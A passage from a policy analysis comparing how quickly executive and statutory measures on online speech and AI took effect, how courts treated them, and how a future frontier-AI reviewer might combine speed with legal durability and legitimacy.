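Speakers have less legal protection than companies. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, and the Legislation Law says that no rule may contravene the constitution, but a citizen cannot ask a court to annul a rule on that ground. The phrase "core socialist values" is much vaguer than "misleading", one of the words that led a court to strike down India's fact-check rule. A user whose chatbot refuses a political question, or whose post a platform deletes to satisfy the CAC, may have no official decision to challenge, because the decision was the company's.

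## What separates the measures that lasted from those that fell

The table compares the measures. Days to force are counted from the first published or signed text or, for a statute, from the first vote or formal proposal. Days to the first ruling are counted from the date of issue.

| Measure | Instrument | Days to force | Days to first ruling | Ground or result | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
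| Pakistan, cybercrime ordinance (2022) | Emergency decree | 0 | About 50 | No urgency; rights | Court |
| Thailand, Regulation No. 29 (2021) | Emergency regulation | 1 | 8 | Ultra vires | Maker, after an injunction |
| Brazil, Provisional Measure 1,068 (2021) | Emergency decree | 0 | 8 | No urgency | Court and head of Congress |
| France, TikTok block (2024) | Emergency order | 1 | 9 | Disproportionate | Maker, before the annulment |
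| US, WeChat ban (2020) | Emergency order | 45 (planned) | 44 | Free speech | Successor, after an injunction |
| US, TikTok ban (2020) | Emergency order | 52 (planned) | 52 | Ultra vires | Successor, after an injunction |
| US, TikTok statute (2024) | Statute | 312 | Under 270 | Upheld | Nobody, but a president suspended it |
| India, fact-check rule (2023) | Delegated rule | Never operated | 300 | Free speech; ultra vires | Court |
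| India, AI advisory (2024) | Guidance | 0 | None | Untested | Maker |
| India, AI content rules (2026) | Delegated rule | About 120 | None on validity | Challenges pending | Nobody |
| US, survey of AI developers (2024) | Survey under an executive order | 88 | None | Untested | Successor |
| US, Diffusion Rule (2025) | Interim final rule | 122 (planned) | None | Untested | Successor |
| US, letter to Anthropic (2026) | Company-specific order | 0 | None | Untested | Maker |
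| US, rule on remote use of chips (2026) | Interim final rule | 3 | None | Untested | Nobody |
| EU, AI Act amendment (2026) | Statute | 250 | None | Untested | Nobody |
| UK, protest regulations (2023) | Delegated rule | Under 180 | About 11 months | Ultra vires | Court |
| UK, online safety thresholds (2025) | Delegated rule | Over a year from the act | Under a year | Upheld | Nobody |
| China, four AI rules (2022 to 2026) | Ministry rules | 126 to 352 | None | No court can annul them | Nobody |

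Judges suspended or struck down eight of these measures. In six cases, the executive lacked either the power it claimed or the emergency that would have given it that power. The other two rulings, on WeChat and New Caledonia, were based on rights. None of the eight measures fell for lack of public consultation.

Who a measure affects explains the losses better than speed alone. No judge has ruled against the letter to Anthropic or the November chip rule, though both took effect about as fast as the Thai and Brazilian measures. Measures restricting speech affect people who don't need the regulator's goodwill. Journalists, app users, a comedian, political parties and civil liberties groups brought most of the successful challenges, but AI developers have to keep dealing with the officials they would be suing. Nobody challenged President Biden's 2023 order on AI before his successor revoked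 it, as Mark and Scher note, although critics thought it misused the Defense Production Act. So an AI measure's survival is weak evidence that it was lawful.

In the United States, the executive itself has been the main threat to AI measures. The 2023 order lasted 448 days, the Diffusion Rule 120 days and the letter to Anthropic 18 days, and no court ended any of them. The two statutes are still in force, but two is a small sample, and a president suspended one for a year.

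These counts are not success rates, because four of the measures are in the table only because courts rejected them, and a lawsuit makes any measure easier to find. For example, Thailand's Regulation No. 27, which the court did not suspend, is much less well known than the similar No. 29. A fair sample would include hundreds of routine measures that nobody took to court.

### How long rules take, and how often agencies skip steps

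Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study in which Public Citizen, a consumer group, timed US rules from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. Economically significant rules took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. The average was over four years when an agency first published an advance notice of its plans, though agencies may issue such notices mainly for the hardest subjects.

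These averages are far longer than the eight months that Mark and Scher allow for White House review and public comment. White House review usually takes less than the permitted 90 days. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey critical of regulation, reports roughly two and a half months. Much of the remaining time must go to research, drafting and answering comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes a recent air-quality standard for fine particles, for which the agency took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Companies would have as much reason to fight over a computing threshold for AI models, which is also one number.

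Agencies often avoid part of this process. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive for Congress. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a draft. A major rule is one with a large economic effect, typically $100 million a year or more. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) identified 128 such cases among the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025, or 11 per cent. Part of this apparent fall may come from a change in method, because the later audit counted only rules that agencies had labelled "interim final" or "direct final". The pandemic accounts for 55 of the 128. In other years, agencies issued between two and ten major rules this way.

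Agencies that skipped notice and comment usually relied on the good-cause exception. It can also remove the normal 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. Courts have been more willing to accept this justification when advance notice would itself cause harm. Mark and Scher cite 1970s cases about oil prices, in which announcing a rule early could have disrupted the market. An AI regulator could make a similar argument about a weakness in a model, since a public draft would help attackers find it.

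GAO did not judge whether the agencies' claims of good cause were justified, and it did not count lawsuits. A rule's chance of being voided depends on how likely it is to be challenged as well as how often agencies lose in court. If judges void half the rules that people challenge, but people challenge only one rule in twenty, the average rule has a 2.5 per cent chance of being voided. A rule that removes a popular product from the market will almost certainly be challenged, so its chance is much closer to one half.

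### A worked example

Choosing between a rule and a statute involves a tradeoff between delay and legal risk. Suppose a government wants developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities. It can issue a rule that takes effect in three months, but each year there is about a 30 per cent chance that a court voids it. Or it can seek a statute, which takes two years to pass but then has only about a 5 per cent chance of being voided each year.

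Call the delay d, and the period the government cares about T, both in years. The hazard h is the rate at which courts void measures of this kind, which the example assumes is constant. A hazard of 0.36 means a 30 per cent chance of losing in any one year, because 1 − e^(−0.36) is about 0.30. A measure that takes effect at time d has a probability of e^(−hs) of still being in force s years later. Adding up that probability over the remaining T − d years gives the expected years in force:

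(1 − e^(−h(T−d))) / h

For the rule, d is 0.25 and h is 0.36. For the statute, d is 2 and h is 0.05.

| Period | Rule | Statute certain to pass | Statute with a 50% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 years | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

If the statute is certain to pass, the rule does better over periods shorter than about four years and three months, and the statute does better over longer ones. But bills often fail. If the chance of passage is 50 per cent, the statute's figures halve, and it overtakes the rule only after about eight years. Few people would plan AI policy that far ahead. On these numbers, a government that doubts its bill will pass has good reason to issue a rule.

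A government could also issue a rule while pursuing a statute. If the rule applies until the statute arrives, and continues if the bill fails, the expected protection over five years is about 3.2 years, more than either option gives alone. This assumes the rule does not make legislators less likely to act, but it might, because a problem that seems under control is easier to postpone.

The assumption of a constant hazard is also doubtful. In the American cases the risk jumped when a new president took office, so a rule issued in a president's last week is much more likely to fall early than one issued in the first. More fundamentally, the formula treats every year in force as a benefit, though many people would count each year of India's fact-check rule as a loss.

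### What executive rules cost in legitimacy

The calculation also leaves out whether the people subject to the rule have reason to accept it. Susan Rose-Ackerman, a scholar of comparative administrative law, and her colleagues address this problem in *Due Process of Lawmaking* (2015), which compares the United States, South Africa and the European Union, among others. They argue that ministers and agencies also make law, so their procedures need democratic standards of their own and cannot rely entirely on an earlier vote in parliament.

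*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Good results are not enough to produce that belief. Social media companies made it far easier to publish and organise, yet people still asked why a few firms should set the rules for public speech. Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises should make important rules and give reasons that ordinary people can follow, and that anyone affected should be able to get an impartial review. The paper is mainly about AI systems and the companies behind them, but the officials who regulate those companies can fail the same tests.

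Governments give up public participation first when they want to save time. Indians had no chance to comment on the three-hour takedown deadline before it bound platforms. American agencies now usually ask for comments after issuing an interim rule. GAO found that they did so for 115 of 116 such rules and received comments on 109 of them. But 64 of the 116 never led to a further final rule in which the agency could answer the comments, so people who commented may never have learned whether anyone considered what they said.

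Secrecy is harder to defend than haste, and the clearest case is the Trump administration's unpublished framework for frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by former White House adviser Dean Ball, argued that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it. Abiri's point about opaque AI systems, that a correct decision looks arbitrary if people cannot learn the reasons for it, applies here too.

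Company-specific orders do the most damage to equal treatment. In the 24 hours before the letter to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Amazon competes with Anthropic. It may have been entirely right, and a firm that discovers a danger ought to report it. But a smaller developer with the same evidence might not have reached a cabinet secretary that day, and Anthropic had little chance to contest the claim before the order arrived.

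Accountability depends on knowing both why officials acted and who was responsible. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* separates these questions and argues that the US Supreme Court has mostly clarified who was responsible. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Voters can now more easily blame the president for what those agencies do, but that helps them only a little when the reasons are secret and they have one vote every four years to judge thousands of decisions.

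### Agencies can be more open than legislatures

Executive rules can plausibly gain legitimacy from the way officials make them. In *Delegating for Trust*, Stiglitz (2018) suggests that Congress often delegates because it lacks voters' trust. If it lacked only expertise, it could hire more experts, or ask agencies for advice and write the rules itself. In 1933 Congress itself separated commercial banking from investment banking, but in 2010 it left much of the same question to agencies. Voters suspect that lobbyists and donors shape its laws, and its members cannot easily prove otherwise. An agency has to publish its draft, respond to objections and justify its choice, and a court can check that it did.

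The legislative record in this field gives the argument some support. British ministers added their chatbot power to a bill late in its passage, while India's ministry consulted on its labelling rules and improved them. GAO's 2012 audit found that agencies often improved their rules when they answered public comments.

But Stiglitz argues that the procedures are what make an agency more trustworthy than a legislature. His defence covers a rule made with notice, reasons and court review, and gives almost no support to an unpublished framework or a private letter. When supporters of quick executive action remove any of these steps to save time, they weaken the best argument for letting the executive decide.

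### The case for leaving AI to the courts

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that most new AI rules, whether legislative or executive, are unnecessary. Fraud committed with a cloned voice is already fraud, he says, and the general law of contract, negligence and product liability can deal with AI as it dealt with earlier inventions. The common law, which judges develop case by case, consists largely of broad standards such as "reasonable care". Judges apply these standards after the facts are known, whereas a legislature or agency has to predict the facts when it writes a precise rule. Dickinson also expects large technology companies to shape any special rules in their own favour, and officials to enforce them selectively.

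His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it to stop hackers from breaking into government systems, then extended it in 1996 to nearly every computer connected to the internet. Because the act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", employers and prosecutors could use it against people who merely broke a workplace computer policy. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a number-plate database for personal reasons.

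This is a good warning about vague powers over new technology, including old statutes that officials stretch to cover AI. It is less convincing as evidence for relying on courts, since judges needed 25 years after the 1996 extension to settle what the act meant. Ordinary lawsuits also work best when an identifiable person causes a harm that money can repair. Fraud against a bank customer using a cloned voice may meet those conditions if the police find the culprit. An engineered epidemic would not, because no developer could compensate the victims and the trial would come too late to prevent anything. Mark and Scher make this argument for acting in advance.

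Dickinson's worry about regulators' incentives still matters for any licensing scheme. He points out that the Food and Drug Administration takes the blame when it approves a harmful drug, but few people notice the patients who suffer because it delayed a good one. An official who licenses AI models would face the same imbalance. Ball thinks this was already happening in June 2026 and that, without a published standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release.

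### Designs that keep some of the speed

Most of the measures that lost in court lacked a legal power or an emergency, so the most useful precaution is a precise enabling clause. Mark and Scher explain that under the major questions doctrine, the statute must make clear that a policy such as restricting the release of model weights is within the agency's authority, though Congress need not list every policy in advance. A clause might let an agency "suspend the release of a model for up to 30 days if it finds in writing that the model would substantially help people make biological weapons". This wording specifies the action, the reason and the time limit, and lets the agency choose the tests.

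It also matters whom the clause covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball gives several reasons in a later essay. Developers need less and less computing power to reach a given ability, so a threshold based on training compute soon becomes outdated. Future models may also change weekly or differ between users, and some risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. But a small company, or one that modifies somebody else's published model, could escape the rules. A power to add such a company after a written finding would reduce that problem.

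Sunset clauses suit emergency measures. The French block failed largely because it was set to last until the riots ended, with no fixed end date. A fixed date forces the government to justify the measure again, but only if renewal takes some effort. The long American emergency over Iran shows how routine renewal can become. Limiting the number of renewals, or requiring new evidence for each one, would be a stronger check than a date alone.

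Taking comments after adopting a rule lets an agency act first and correct its mistakes later, but GAO's figures suggest that the correction often does not happen. In 2012 GAO recommended that the White House budget office issue guidance encouraging agencies to answer such comments. The office saw little benefit in this, and the recommendation is still open. Congress could solve the problem more directly by letting agencies issue interim rules just as quickly but making each rule expire after, say, six months unless the agency has published its answers.

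Legislative ratification goes further, because the measure lapses unless the legislature approves it. Brazil's provisional measures and Britain's urgent regulations work this way. American law mostly requires Congress to act to stop a rule. A major rule normally waits 60 days so that Congress can reject it by joint resolution, and it survives if Congress does nothing. Requiring Congress to approve an emergency rule would give the rule much stronger consent, but it would also let a deadlocked Congress kill a useful rule without anyone having to argue against it. I would therefore reserve ratification for severe measures, such as a nationwide ban on a service, and let technical rules stand unless the legislature objects.

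An agency can publish its legal basis, the type of danger and the remedy while keeping the details of an exploit in a classified annex. Fast court review then lets someone test those reasons. Mark and Scher describe the safeguards that American courts expect when officials license protected speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts do not require all of these when a licensing scheme does not depend on content, and nobody yet knows whether they will treat a model as speech. A licensing law that included all four safeguards would be legally safer whichever way they rule.

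Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June 2026 order shows why the court timetable needs to cover interim relief as well as the final judgment. A statute could let both customers and developers sue, send the case directly to an appeals court, and require the court to decide within a few days whether to suspend the order. If the order ended before that decision, the case would still be moot.

### Proposals for a statutory reviewer

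Rasser combines several of these features in a plan for a new American agency. It would normally review a frontier model in the 30 days before release, with outside experts checking the results. If someone reported an acute danger, the agency could carry out a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order, with a written decision due within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Remedies would range from a patch and extra monitoring for a narrow weakness to restricted access for a dangerous ability with unreliable safeguards.

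Three days is very little time to test a model. Rasser answers that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already held from the earlier review. That answer is reasonable if the claim is about a way around a known safeguard, but less so if it is about an ability that nobody had thought to test. The agency would also need far more staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser wants to build on, has about 30 people and has received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped version.

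The plan might not have shortened the June interruption, since a temporary order could last up to 30 days before the agency explained its reasons, and the government lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. But an agency that could require a patch or stricter filters would have had less reason to cut off every foreign user of both models, and its written findings would have given a court something to review.

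Independence is the harder problem. Rasser wants fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, protected funding and conflict-of-interest rules, so that neither industry nor the White House can control it. He published the plan in July 2026, a few weeks after *Slaughter*. If a president can remove the leaders at will, fixed terms protect them much less than they once would have. That makes published findings, GAO audits and court review more important, because they do not depend on who holds the office.

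A scheduled review also costs developers money. Ball notes that they recover a large part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up, so losing 30 days of sales is substantial. Rasser expects most of the review to run alongside tests that developers already carry out. This seems plausible for a company that shares its model early, but much less so for one that finishes it a week before launch.

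Ball prefers private auditors that the government would license, as it does in accounting. They could pay salaries that agencies cannot match, and they would begin by checking whether each company follows its own safety framework. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he presented the proposal as his own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), by contrast, wants the government to have the final say over standards, with a clearly defined procedure for pausing a model. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complains that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Ball would reply that nobody outside the companies yet knows how to write a good standard. Both may be right, in which case the companies' frameworks are a sensible starting point but would make poor final standards.

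*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills Congress could choose from: a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release, which would put something like the administration's present practice into law. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. The June order was so doubtful because it was unclear whether the government had the power at all, and any of the three bills would settle that. The executive is still moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

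### Exempting the reviewer from notice and comment

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt a new agency from notice and comment, White House review, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. They estimate that this approval alone can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. An agency might need new approval each time it changed its safety tests.

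During the pandemic, Congress told the Small Business Administration to issue rules for emergency payroll loans without taking public comment first, and the agency issued 30. But those rules gave out money, which few people sue to prevent. Export controls, which are also exempt from prior comment, are a closer precedent, and the letter to Anthropic shows both the speed and the danger of that exemption.

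The three exemptions have very different drawbacks. Public comment takes the least time in Mark and Scher's timetable. It is also the only step that reliably brings in people outside government, and it helps an agency find errors and build the record it will need in court. Congress could save most of the time by exempting the agency from the paperwork law and limiting each White House review to, say, ten days, while keeping a comment period of three or four weeks. If waiting that long would be dangerous, the agency can already invoke the good-cause exception.

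Even the full exemption would leave much of the delay in place. A typical significant rule takes two and a half years, and the agency would still have to do the research and write reasons that survive review. Mark and Scher accept that the agency's criteria must not be arbitrary. A narrower exemption might therefore be enough. The agency could change a number or a test quickly, within limits that Congress had set, and publish its evidence on the same day. It would have to ask the public before imposing a new duty or covering a new group of companies.
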